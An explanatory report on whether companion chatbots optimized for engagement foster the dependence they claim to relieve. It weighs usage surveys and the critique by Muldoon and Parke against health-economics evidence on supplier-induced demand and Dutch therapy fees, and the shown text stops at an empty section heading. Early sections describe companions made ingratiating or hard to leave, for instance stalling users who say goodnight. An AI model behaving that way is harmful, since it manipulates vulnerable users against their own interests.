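# Could companion AI optimized for engagement create the dependence it claims to relieve?

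## What are companion AI, engagement and dependence?

A companion AI is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. A large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation) replies to what the user types or says. Many of these products store details from earlier chats, so a companion can later ask how a job interview went. People use them for company, advice about other people, flirting, role-play, and comfort when their friends are asleep. Some users say they feel less lonely, but critics suspect that a company has little incentive to end users' loneliness if it earns more from longer conversations.

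### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Some companies sell companionship. Replika gives each user a companion with an avatar and an adjustable personality. On Character.AI, people create characters and chat with them, and Chai is also built around characters. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) finds three features common to such apps: displays of empathy, human-like traits such as a name and a backstory, and adaptation to the individual user.

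Character.AI is the largest of the three. It had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Character.AI破产启示录*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company's former chief executive put the average at 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares that figure with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. The research firm Sacra estimates about 2 million monthly users for Replika and 6 million for Chai.

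General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini become companions when people treat them as such. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop that the AI company Anthropic co-organized, therefore calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, likewise count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. Muldoon and Parke, by contrast, exclude general assistants because, they argue, the financial incentives behind them are "markedly different".

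The narrow definition leaves out most of the people concerned, as the surveys below show. The wide one groups a subscription app for virtual girlfriends with an office tool that somebody consults after a breakup, and a finding about the first may not hold for the second. The rest of this report uses "companion AI" in the wide sense and names the kind of product wherever it matters.

### How many people use it

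*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,026 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, before a month-long trial. A third of them (33%) had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a product designed for companionship. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI for a study, so they may have been more open to the idea than the general public. Companion use was more common among young people and those who already used AI a great deal.

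American figures look similar. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with general assistants. A third of that group, or roughly one in eleven adult internet users, consider the bot a friend.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on an online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, and in most countries they tended to rate the companionship as middling. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. At least a quarter of the whole sample must therefore have had both a friendship of this kind and an AI companion, which means that most of those who had used AI as a companion also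 had a human friend.

*AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) describes a survey of 750 people in the UK in which nearly 1 in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, and 1 in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. So "a third of people" is a fair figure for how many have tried it, and about one in twenty for how many rely on it. Any harm from dependence would fall mostly on the smaller group, which is still a lot of people.

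### How a company optimizes for engagement

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages, sessions or days active. Retention is the share of users who are still using or paying for it after a given time. A company that optimizes for either one repeats a process that is common across consumer software.

A company optimizing a companion AI for engagement starts by choosing a metric, such as average minutes per user per day. Minutes are attractive because the company's servers record them automatically and within hours. The servers don't record loneliness, so somebody would have to ask users about it.

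Next, engineers produce versions of the chatbot that might raise the number. They can train the model, adjusting its internal settings to make the kinds of replies that led to longer conversations more likely. Or, without further training, they can try several models or sets of written instructions and keep whichever scores best.

Then they test on live users. Suppose the company randomly assigns 50,000 people to a new version and another 50,000, called the holdout group, to stay on the old one. After two weeks, the first group averages 42 minutes a day and the holdout group 40. Because the groups are large and were assigned at random, the company can be fairly confident that the new version caused the extra two minutes.

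It ships the winner to everyone and begins again.

Nobody in this loop has to intend harm or even know why the new version won. The extra two minutes might come from a chatbot that remembers the name of the user's sister, or equally from one that asks a new question each time the user tries to say goodnight. Both score the same on the metric, and after fifty rounds the product may contain many features of both kinds. Knox and colleagues list misaligned optimization targets among the likely causes of harmful traits in companions. They name XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft released in Asia in 2014, as one that its makers explicitly optimized for engagement metrics.

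### Reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction

People use these four words loosely, and much of the disagreement about companion AI comes from sliding between them.

Reliance is counting on something to do a job. A driver who always follows satellite navigation relies on it, and may have forgotten how to read a map, but still gets home. Attachment is an emotional bond, with pleasure in the other's company and some distress at parting. A child who cries when her grandmother leaves is attached to her, which is no cause for concern. Dependence is continued or growing use that the person finds hard to stop and that no longer brings matching benefit. For example, someone might watch short videos until one in the morning despite enjoying them less than they did a year ago and repeatedly trying to stop at eleven. Addiction is the severe end, where a person has lost control and carries on despite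 serious harm, like a gambler who borrows to keep playing after losing their savings.

Surveys seldom separate these concepts. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 39% of US users of language models say they are growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This finding concerns reliance on AI for thinking and doesn't show that two in five users are hooked on a companion. The word "addicted" is used even more broadly. Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones.

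A distinction that Kirk and colleagues take from psychology helps separate dependence from a healthy habit. Liking is the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. People usually want what they like, but they can also go on wanting something that they like less and less. Falling pleasure alone doesn't prove there is a problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that the excitement of a long marriage or friendship also fades while the attachment deepens, which is healthy because the relationship brings growing understanding and connection. The warning sign is wanting that grows while the benefit does not. In mild cases, the person loses whatever the time displaces, such as sleep, exercise or seeing people. In severe cases, the person continues despite outright psychological harm.

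### The charge and the reply

Muldoon and Parke call their case against companion apps the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". A lonely person comes to the app for relief, but competition pushes the developer to maximize engagement and charge for it. The more the person depends on the companion, the more revenue and data they bring in, so developers can "profit from prolonging the very loneliness problem they claim to solve".

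They describe three ways this could work. First, constant affirmation makes the app a user's main way to steady their mood, and leaving gets harder as the companion starts to feel like a friend. Second, the company holds all the control, because it can change a companion's personality or charge for a feature, while only the user can be hurt. Third, time with an undemanding companion can replace time with people, so the user loses practice at harder relationships. They also point to Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma.

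Muldoon and Parke's article is theoretical, drawing on political economy and cultural studies, and they did not measure dependence or wellbeing themselves. They also conclude more from some of their evidence than it supports. In early 2023 Replika's maker briefly removed erotic role-play, and some users were so distraught that moderators of online forums posted suicide-prevention information. Muldoon and Parke treat such reactions as proof that the strategy of deepening emotional investment works. The episode shows that users were attached and how exposed they are to a company's decisions. It does not show whether they had been getting a benefit that matched their use, because people also grieve for things that were good for them.

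The reply to the charge is that people may use companions heavily simply because they find them valuable. People who spend an hour a day with a companion could do other things with that hour, and they keep choosing the companion. Muldoon and Parke partly agree. They accept that when users value a service, the company's interest can align with theirs, until retaining them comes at the expense of their wellbeing. The Rainie and Anderson poll that found worries about dependence also found mostly positive reactions among users of language models. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Downes (2026) considers users' accounts of feeling understood and well advised, and sides with "people who need these things" and have not found them by traditional means. Muldoon and Parke's account of how public mental health care and community services have withdrawn lends this some support. If the realistic alternative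 to a chatbot is a long waiting list, a fairly poor companion may still be an improvement.

But time spent cannot settle the matter for either side, because usage logs record what people choose and not whether they wish they chose differently. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now and also wants to quit smoking.

### An older version of the problem

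Medicine has lived with a similar suspicion for much longer. A doctor usually knows better than the patient what the patient needs, and may also earn more by providing more of it. Health economists speak of induced demand when a provider creates demand by influencing the client against the client's best interests as the provider understands them. Much of their evidence comes from comparing ways of paying:

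- Fee-for-service is payment for each unit of service delivered, such as a visit, a scan or an hour of therapy.
- Capitation is a fixed payment per enrolled person per period, however much service that person uses.
- Salary is a fixed payment for the provider's working time, regardless of how many patients or procedures fill it.
- Outcome-based payment depends on a measured improvement in the client, for instance a lower score on a depression questionnaire.

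### Four claims in one question

The full charge that companion AI optimized for engagement creates the dependence it claims to relieve requires four things to be true: more use brings the company more money, the company optimizes for use, the optimized product behaves differently towards people, and those people end up more dependent without being better off. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

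The claim about money is already in some doubt. Character.AI's 20 million users spent 75 minutes a day on it, but only about 139,000 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, paid for a subscription. 杨 reports that the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million a month even though its advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Computing, which every user message requires, made up 45% of its costs.

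Even if a company has a motive to optimize for engagement, that doesn't prove it does so. Muldoon and Parke infer what companies optimize for mainly from market pressure and how the products look. Stronger evidence would come from inside the companies, such as the targets managers set, the experiments engineers ran, and the versions they rejected. A company can also try to increase use while losing money on it, to impress investors or find a buyer.

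Researchers can test whether optimization changes a chatbot's behaviour by comparing versions of it. But a chatbot could also become ingratiating and hard to leave without anyone setting an engagement target. Developers typically train models to win people's approval in short, separate exchanges, as Kirk and colleagues note, and people then use them for months. If that training caused the problem, the product would be the same for users, but changing how the company earns its money would do little to fix it.

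The claim about users is the hardest to establish, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out companions. Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected their social lives, or something else caused both. Judging whether users are "better off" also requires a comparison. Knox and colleagues compare a user's situation with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one, and count the user as harmed if they are worse off than in at least one of them. By that standard, a companion could make someone less lonely than they would have been without it and still harm them, if a better-designed one would have helped them more.

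## Do health providers create demand when they are paid per service?

The case against companion AI assumes that a financial motive changes behaviour. Health economists have been testing that assumption on doctors since the 1970s. They find that many doctors provide more care when it earns them more, though the increase is usually modest. Establishing this took decades because several innocent explanations would produce similar figures.

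### What counts as induced demand

The idea goes back to *Supplier-Induced Demand* (Evans, 1974), which found that Canadian doctors charged higher fees, and billed more in total, in areas with more doctors per head. More sellers should normally mean lower prices and less business for each of them, so Evans concluded that doctors were generating some of the demand themselves.

*Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000), a review of how doctors respond to incentives, later gave the usual definition of inducement, which depends on what the provider believes is best for the client. Under this definition, talking a reluctant patient into an operation the doctor believes they need is not inducement, since patients go to doctors for that sort of advice.

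A surgeon who sincerely recommends a useless operation isn't inducing demand in McGuire's sense either. *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* (Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "Lake Wobegon Effect", in which surgeons come to believe that an operation of little value works better in their own hands. Such a surgeon could still harm many patients and earn well from it.

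Some economists prefer a standard that doesn't depend on the doctor's sincerity. *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care* (Wilensky and Rossiter, 1983) describes one in which care is induced when it goes beyond what the patient would pay for if they knew as much as the doctor. The sincere surgeon does induce demand by that standard. Researchers can rarely observe what a doctor privately believes or what a better-informed patient would have chosen, so nearly all the evidence is indirect.

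### The provider's choice

A simple formula shows what the indirect evidence should look like. Suppose a provider chooses the quantity of care, x, that makes the following as large as possible:

U = B(x) + α · profit(x)

B(x) is the patient's benefit as the provider understands it, and profit(x) is what the provider earns. The agency weight, α, is how heavily the provider weighs profit against the patient's benefit. A provider with an α of zero cares only about the patient. One with an α of 0.25 would give up a dollar's worth of the patient's benefit for anything over four dollars of profit.

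If each unit of care earns a profit of m, the provider keeps adding care until B′(x) = −α · m, where B′(x) is the patient's benefit from a little more care and α is the weight the provider gives profit relative to that benefit. When α and m are both positive, B′(x) is negative at that point, so the provider stops only after additional care has begun to do the patient slightly more harm than good.

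For example, a physiotherapist might be treating a patient's knee. Insurance covers the bill, but sessions take time and cause discomfort, and six is the best number for the patient. The benefit of x sessions, in dollars, is B(x) = 180 − 5(x − 6)², which peaks at $180 for six sessions. One extra session reduces the benefit by $5, two by $20 and three by $45. If the physiotherapist makes $40 a session and has an α of 0.25, they do best by choosing seven sessions. Compared with six sessions, the patient loses $5 and the physiotherapist gains $40. The patient loses so little from a small excess like this that a fairly conscientious person might recommend it, and the patient would struggle to notice.

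Now suppose the insurer cuts the fee, so that the profit on a session drops to $20.

| Situation | α | Profit per session | Sessions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider cares only about the patient | 0 | $40 | 6 |
| Provider gives profit some weight | 0.25 | $40 | 7 |
| Fee cut, same α | 0.25 | $20 | 6.5 |
| Fee cut, and α rises | 0.75 | $20 | 7.5 |

The fall from 7 to 6.5 is the substitution effect. An extra session now pays less, so the physiotherapist has less reason to recommend it. The rise to 7.5 comes from the income effect. People who have lost income tend to care more about the next dollar, which in this formula means a higher α. Here α rises enough for the income effect to outweigh the substitution effect, so the patient gets more sessions at the lower fee. If α had stayed the same, there would have been no income effect.

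In McGuire and Pauly's (1991) model, doctors with no income effect maximize profit, while doctors with a very strong one aim for a target income and make up whatever they lose. McGuire's later review of the evidence rejected the target-income theory. Between these extremes, theory alone does not determine whether a fee cut will lead to more care or less.

A firmer prediction is that an income effect will lead doctors to provide more of their other services when an insurer cuts the fee for just one. Those services pay as much as before, and the doctors now need the money more.

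### Do more surgeons mean more surgery?

The first studies compared different areas. If an area gains surgeons but no extra patients, each surgeon has less work and earns less. If surgeons responded by recommending more operations, the number of operations per resident would rise.

According to *Physician-Induced Demand*, Johnson's (2014) review of the field, Fuchs (1978) found that 10% more surgeons per head led to 3% more surgery. Cromwell and Mitchell (1986), also cited in the review, used more data and smaller areas and found that the same increase led to 1.3% more elective surgery.

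The obvious objection is that surgeons move to places where people want surgery. Fuchs tried to get around this by first predicting the number of surgeons in a city from features that attract surgeons but shouldn't affect anyone's need for an operation, such as hotel revenue. He then compared the amount of surgery with the predicted number of surgeons instead of the actual number. This works only if hotel revenue is connected with surgery only through the number of surgeons. But a prosperous city may have both higher hotel revenue and more generous health insurance, and people with generous insurance agree to more operations.

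Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, tested Fuchs's method by applying it to births. Obstetricians can influence how a baby is delivered but have almost no influence on whether a woman becomes pregnant. The method still wrongly indicated that more obstetricians cause more births, partly because some women travel to areas with more obstetricians to give birth, and their babies are counted there instead of where the mothers live. Surgeons may still induce some operations, but Fuchs could have got a positive result even if they induced none.

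Wilensky and Rossiter tested for induced demand more directly, using a survey of 14,000 American households in 1977 and 1978 that asked who arranged each visit to a doctor. Patients had arranged 52% of visits and doctors 39%; the rest were referrals or unknown. Doctors arranged more visits in areas with more doctors per head. But after adjusting for each patient's insurance and health, Wilensky and Rossiter found that the number of doctors made no detectable difference to the chance of surgery or to total spending that doctors initiated. They concluded that inducement "does not appear to be large". Their data don't show which follow-up appointments were needed, so the extra visits may have been medically justified.

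### What obstetricians did when births fell

A better test needs something that cuts doctors' incomes without changing what patients need or pay. Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, used the 13.5% fall in American births per head between 1970 and 1982. Obstetricians could recover some of the lost income by performing more caesareans, which paid about 40% more than a normal delivery in the late 1970s and often took less time.

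In their model, a doctor values income but dislikes inducing demand, either out of conscience or because patients eventually avoid doctors who overtreat. A fall in births lowers the doctor's income, so each extra dollar matters more relative to that dislike. It doesn't change the fee for either kind of delivery, so there is no substitution effect of the kind that complicates studies of fee cuts.

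Gruber and Owings used records of more than 250,000 births and found that caesareans rose most in the states where births fell most. A 10% fall in births per head went with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the share of babies delivered by caesarean.

Riskier births probably don't explain the result, which hardly changed after Gruber and Owings allowed for birth weight, newborn deaths and recorded complications. Medical need is an even less likely explanation for the differences by insurance. Private insurers paid the most extra for a caesarean, while uninsured patients often didn't pay their bills. For the same 10% fall in births, the caesarean rate rose by 1.15 percentage points among privately insured women and 0.65 among uninsured women. After allowing for complications, the gap was wider, with increases of 1.1 and 0.27 points. This is about as good as evidence from ordinary records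 gets, though Gruber and Owings admit that they could not rule out every other explanation.

A 10% fall in births cut an obstetrician's income by about 5%, and the extra caesareans made up only about a tenth of that loss. Obstetricians may have made up more in other ways, since about half of their income came from gynaecology. Financial pressure also caused less than half of the rise in caesareans, which went from 5.5% of births in 1970 to more than three times that rate in 1982. The fall in births accounts for 16% of the rise, or 32% on a broader measure that also counts the growing number of obstetricians. Common explanations for much of the rest are fear of lawsuits and the use of fetal monitors, which alert doctors to possible distress in the baby.

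### What happens when fees change

Governments change doctors' fees often and by large amounts, so researchers have many cases to study. In 1976 Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lowered its fees in Denver and raised them in the surrounding parts of Colorado. According to Johnson, Rice (1983) found that a 10% fee cut led to 6.1% more medical services and 2.7% more surgery.

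The best-known study, Yip (1998), examined coronary bypass surgery. A 1987 law had cut the Medicare fee for the operation, and Yip followed 232 chest surgeons in New York and Washington State from 1987 to 1989. *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, a US health research agency's summary of the study, reports that the surgeons performed more bypasses and shifted towards costlier ones. They recouped about 70% of the income they had lost. They also operated more on privately insured patients, as the income effect predicts. Johnson adds that the surgeons who lost the most responded the most.

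The fee cut affected an unusually large share of these surgeons' income, though. Healthcare Economist's *Effect of decreasing Medicare reimbursement rates on CABG surgeries* (2010) notes that the response will probably be smaller where a cut affects less of a doctor's income. It also notes that some of the apparent shift to more complex bypasses may have been a change in how surgeons coded operations on the bill. If so, part of the 70% reflects changes in billing rather than in treatment.

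Actuaries at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, have customarily used a lower figure, assuming that doctors make up half of any lost revenue. On that assumption, a practice whose Medicare revenue would otherwise fall from $10,000 to $9,000 would recover $500 by providing more services or more intensive ones. But when Janet Mitchell and her colleagues studied six groups of procedures, including cataract surgery and hip replacement, they found significant evidence of such an offset in only two.

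Other doctors have done the opposite, providing more care when fees rose. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999) studied caesarean fees under Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. According to Johnson, a 10% higher fee led to 8.4% more caesareans among Medicaid patients. These patients make up a small part of most obstetricians' practices, so the fee barely affected the doctors' total income and the substitution effect outweighed the income effect. The trade publisher MPA Media cites a similar result from Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in which a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care, mainly in elective procedures.

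Lower fees led chest surgeons to operate more, while higher fees led obstetricians to operate more. The formula is consistent with both results, which makes it hard to test with fee changes alone. Finding no response wouldn't refute it either, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

One way to separate the effects is to study reforms where only one should operate. *Do hospitals react to increasing prices by supplying fewer services?* (Salm and Wuebker) examines a German reform that raised the general level of prices for some hospitals and lowered it for others, without making any type of patient more lucrative relative to the rest. Hospitals whose prices rose supplied fewer services, which is hard to explain without an income effect.

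*Physician Induced Demand and Financial Incentives*, Meier's study of a large fee reform, separately measured how doctors switched between services and how they changed the volume of care. Doctors provided more of the services that the reform made more attractive and fewer of those it made less attractive. They also held more consultations, especially when they had lost a lot of revenue. The extra volume accounted for most of the change in total costs, while switching between services had little effect.

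### Fully informed patients could produce the same pattern

Even if doctors clearly change how much care they provide when fees change, that doesn't prove they are influencing what patients want. McGuire distinguishes three ways doctors can affect the quantity of care, and only one is induced demand. Doctors can also set the quantity directly, because a patient can't buy half an operation or resell a consultation. Or they can honestly attract more demand by changing the quality of their care, for instance by putting in more effort.

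A physiotherapist who sets the quantity of care can provide too much of it without misleading the patient. Suppose the patient knows everything the physiotherapist knows, including that six sessions would be best, but the physiotherapist offers eight sessions or nothing. The patient accepts, because eight sessions are still worth $160 to them, which is much better than an untreated knee. If the fee went up, the physiotherapist might insist on nine. A researcher looking at the bills would see care rising with the fee, just as if the physiotherapist had exaggerated the state of the knee.

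For this reason Johnson treats the Medicaid caesareans as compatible with induced demand but not as evidence for it. Cases where doctors do more after losing income are stronger evidence. A profit-maximizing doctor with informed patients would already have chosen the most profitable quantity, so a fall in income would give them no reason to change it. But this test would miss doctors with no income effect, who induce the same amount of demand at every level of income.

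Patients may also ask for more care after a fee cut, because many of them pay a share of the bill and the cut makes care cheaper for them. Johnson raises this possibility about Rice's Colorado study. The evidence from obstetricians is stronger here, because a fall in the national birth rate does not make a caesarean cheaper for patients.

### Patients who know what doctors know

If doctors induce demand by exploiting what patients don't know, they should have less success with well-informed patients, and the best-informed patients are other doctors.

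Early studies found evidence against the theory that doctors induce demand. Bunker and Brown (1974) found that doctors' families had at least as much surgery as the families of lawyers, ministers and businessmen. Hay and Leahy (1982), with better data on income, insurance and health, also found that medical families used more care. These results could mean that doctors don't induce demand, but Bunker and Brown concluded that doctors simply have more appetite for medicine. That may be right, but the same kind of explanation could be used to defend any theory against contrary evidence.

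Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) found the opposite in Switzerland. The average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have had one of seven major operations. Doctors differ from other people in many ways besides medical knowledge, which weakens all three studies.

Johnson and Rehavi (2015) made a much more convincing comparison by also examining financial incentives. They found that American doctors giving birth were about 10% less likely than comparable women to have a caesarean. Only a quarter of this gap came from doctors choosing different hospitals or obstetricians. They then looked at hospitals owned by health maintenance organizations, insurers that provide care themselves and have less to gain from an extra procedure. Financial incentives affected the treatment of other mothers but had little effect on the treatment of mothers who were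 doctors. A dislike of caesareans among doctors would explain the gap, but not why the incentives mainly affected other women's treatment. The doctors also had better health outcomes, so they don't seem to have missed operations they needed.

In an experiment designed to make the patients identical, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2010) sent actors posing as patients to doctors in China, who had a financial incentive to prescribe. Some actors made a remark showing that they knew when a prescription was appropriate. According to Johnson, doctors prescribed 25% more often to those who did not.

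A doctor might have taken the remark as a hint that the patient didn't want drugs, in which case the doctor was being polite, not abandoning an attempt to mislead. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, ran further visits to separate the possible motives. They concluded that antibiotics were overused largely because of the financial incentive, not because doctors thought that patients wanted the drugs or would benefit from them. This finding fits McGuire's definition unusually closely, because the definition depends on what the doctor believes. They also found that a token gift, such as a pen, could significantly change a doctor's behaviour, so even small incentives may sway doctors.

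### Salaried doctors and fee-paid doctors

The most natural comparison is between fee-paid and salaried doctors, but it has a large problem because doctors partly choose how they work. *The effect of physician remuneration on regional variation in hospital treatments*, a Dutch study, found that when patients in an area made 1% more of their visits to fee-paid instead of salaried doctors, cataract treatments there rose by about 0.27%. For varicose veins, doctors in private clinics treated even more patients than fee-paid doctors in general hospitals. The study suggests that entrepreneurial doctors may be drawn to private clinics. In the formula, α differs between doctors, and those with a high α may work where they can gain most from it.

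In a trial published in *Pediatrics* in 1987, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin randomly assigned paediatric residents, who are doctors training in children's medicine, to a salary or to fee-for-service. Johnson lists the trial among the evidence that salaried doctors provide less care. Since chance decided who got which contract, the difference in care can't come from money-minded doctors choosing to work for fees. Random assignment alone can't show whether the salaried group provided too little care or the fee-paid group too much.

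Evidence also comes from a change in how the same doctors were paid. When the Netherlands introduced fee-for-service for patients with social insurance, the care that doctors initiated rose faster for those patients than for others, according to a study by van Dijk and colleagues quoted on The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog.

Larger but less controlled comparisons come from the US military, whose health system treats some patients in its own hospitals, with salaried doctors, and sends others to private doctors who charge fees. *Provider-Induced Demand in the Treatment of Carotid Artery Stenosis* (Nguyen, Smith and colleagues, 2017) studied 10,579 people with a narrowed artery in the neck, which doctors can treat with drugs or with a procedure to clear or widen it. After adjusting for differences such as age and health, the study found that the odds of having a procedure were 63%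 higher with the fee-paid doctors. If 8 in 100 patients of salaried doctors had a procedure, these odds would imply about 12 in 100 for the fee-paid doctors, a smaller increase than the 63% that people often assume.

A higher rate of surgery could still be better for patients. Schoenfeld and colleagues therefore counted the operations that earlier research had identified as low value, such as trimming a torn knee cartilage, with no other repair, in a patient over 40. Among 304,908 joint operations in the same military system between 2016 and 2023, 35% of those done by private surgeons paid per service were low value, compared with 20% of those done in hospitals with salaried surgeons.

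The gap did not hold for every operation. When Schoenfeld and colleagues excluded active-duty personnel, who may have military reasons for surgery, the salaried hospitals had the higher adjusted rate of low-value knee cartilage and ankle operations. Their billing records also do not show how severe each patient's condition was. Paying surgeons a salary seems to remove one reason for needless surgery but leave several others, including habit and sincere overconfidence.

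The gap between fee-paid and salaried doctors is wider for scans than for surgery. *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk*, a study from Alberta, Canada, found that a quarter of low-risk patients had heart imaging overall, but nearly three quarters of those who saw a fee-paid cardiologist did. Patients of salaried cardiologists were significantly less likely to have it. However, the researchers had no information on symptoms, and family doctors may send the more worrying cases to fee-paid cardiologists.

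### How large the effects are

McGuire reviewed the evidence in 2000 and was convinced that "doctors can influence quantity and sometimes do so for their own purposes". The later studies strengthen that judgement. The studies of mothers who are doctors and of antibiotics in China strengthen it most, because they come closest to ruling out informed patients as the explanation.

The size of the effect varies a great deal. Obstetricians, who had other work to fall back on, recovered about a tenth of their lost income through caesareans. Chest surgeons depended heavily on the fee that Congress cut, and they recovered about 70% of theirs through bypasses. The effect also depends on how much room doctors have for judgement. Wilensky and Rossiter found signs of inducement in office visits, where a doctor can always suggest coming back in a month, but none in surgery as a whole. The Dutch study likewise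 found stronger responses in treatments that are sensitive to supply.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much demand providers induce in total. Johnson thinks it is too early to say how much inducement matters to the economy as a whole, because an estimate for one specialty, type of patient and payment method may not apply to others.

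## What happens to talking therapy when pay depends on its length?

Talking therapy is the closest human equivalent to an emotional-support chatbot. The service is a conversation, and neither the client nor the therapist can be sure how much of it is enough. That gives therapists a lot of discretion, so any effect of payment on how much care people get should be visible here. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where a 2008 reform made some therapists' pay jump whenever a treatment passed certain lengths.

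### The Dutch fee staircase

Self-employed psychologists and psychiatrists provided about a tenth of specialist mental health treatments in the Netherlands. Before 2008 they earned a fixed fee for each visit. From 2008 they earned one fee for each treatment episode, which ran from the first consultation until the therapist ended the treatment, or for a year at most. The fee varied a little with the diagnosis and a great deal with the number of minutes. It jumped at 250, 800, 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 minutes and stayed flat in between.

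The table shows the average fees for treating depression between 2008 and 2010, from the working version of *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca, 2014). The last two columns show each fee divided by the hours of treatment.

| Minutes of treatment | Fee | Pay per hour if treatment ends at the start of the band | Pay per hour if it ends just before the next band |
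|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 800 | €1,038 | €249 | €78 |
| 800 to 1,800 | €2,050 | €154 | €68 |
| 1,800 to 3,000 | €3,703 | €123 | €74 |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | €6,374 | €127 | €64 |

A therapist who stops therapy at 2,900 minutes earns €3,703. Another 100 minutes, or about two sessions, raises the fee to €6,374. The extra €2,671 is nearly three quarters of what the therapist earned for the first 48 hours.

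Between the jumps in pay, therapists have an incentive to keep treatment short. A therapist who has just passed 1,800 minutes earns nothing more for the next 1,199, and could spend that time on a new client. Under the formula from the previous section, each extra minute in this range reduces profit, so a therapist who gives profit any weight will stop while the client could still benefit slightly from more.

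The scheme therefore works like a fixed price per case within a band, but like an extreme form of fee-for-service near the top of one.

### What bunching reveals

People recover from depression gradually and at different speeds, so there is no medical reason for treatments of 810 minutes to be far more common than treatments of 790. If therapists ignored the fee, a chart of treatment lengths would be a smooth hump, but if they responded to it, the chart would show fewer treatments than expected just before each fee threshold and an excess just after it, which economists call bunching.

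Douven and colleagues had records of about 1.4 million treatments. The chart for self-employed therapists has clear gaps and spikes at the thresholds, while the chart for large institutions, which provided the other 90% of treatments, is smooth. The institutions are a good comparison group because they recorded minutes in the same way but worked within annual budgets and paid their staff salaries.

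This is stronger evidence of a response to money than most comparisons of fee-paid and salaried doctors, which are always open to the objection that the two groups see different patients. Sicker clients would make treatments longer, but they wouldn't make them end just after the minute at which the fee goes up. The method could also work for some apps, because it requires only a jump in the reward and a precise record of use.

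Douven and colleagues measured the response by estimating the smooth curve that the self-employed therapists' treatments would have followed without jumps. They required the number of treatments missing before each threshold to equal the surplus in the 300 minutes after it. In the published version, Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2015) conclude that therapists pushed 11 to 13% of treatments over a threshold, which raised costs by 7 to 9%. Between thresholds, where pay was flat, therapists kept treatments 2 to 7% shorter than the comparison group.

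In the working version's breakdown for people with depression of similar severity, therapists pushed 8.2% of treatments over the 800-minute threshold and 4.1% over the 1,800-minute one. At 3,000 minutes, where the fee jumps by far the most, the figure was only 0.6% and could have been due to chance, because few treatments last nearly that long. The 800-minute threshold did the most damage because it lies just beyond the most common treatment length, which puts a great many treatments within reach of it. Douven and colleagues suggest that moving it to 500 minutes would reduce the problem.

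The average treatment in this group became only 22 minutes longer (about 2%) but cost insurers €157 more (about 8%). Most clients' treatment did not get longer, but the roughly one in eight whose treatment crossed a threshold had about three extra hours.

### What bunching leaves open

Therapists recorded their own minutes, so some of the bunching may come from false records. A therapist who had spent 785 minutes on a client could write down 805, and until 2014 insurers saw only which band a treatment fell into. Either way, the bunching is evidence that therapists responded to money, but if the records are false, the client got no extra therapy.

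Bunching also doesn't prove that the extra therapy was useless. If therapists tend to stop slightly too early where pay is flat, continuing to the next threshold could bring some clients closer to the best length of treatment. Clients may also have welcomed the extra sessions, since insurance covered almost all of the cost. In McGuire's terms, therapists clearly changed the quantity of care for their own benefit, but it is much less clear that they went against what they believed was good for the client.

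The finding that treatments were 2 to 7% shorter on the flat stretches is less certain than the bunching, because it depends on comparing self-employed therapists with institutions. Across all clients, self-employed therapists' treatments were about 18% shorter. Institutions see sicker people, and most of that gap disappeared when Douven and colleagues compared people with the same diagnosis and similar severity. Some of what remains could reflect differences that the records don't capture. Douven and colleagues acknowledge that even if self-employed therapists did give shorter treatments to similar clients, they may have been giving too little care rather than cutting waste.

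There are no comparable records from before 2008, so nobody can say whether the staircase was better or worse than the fee per visit that it replaced. A fee per visit also rewards longer treatment, but with a small step every hour instead of a large one every ten or twenty.

### American therapists on fixed payments and fees

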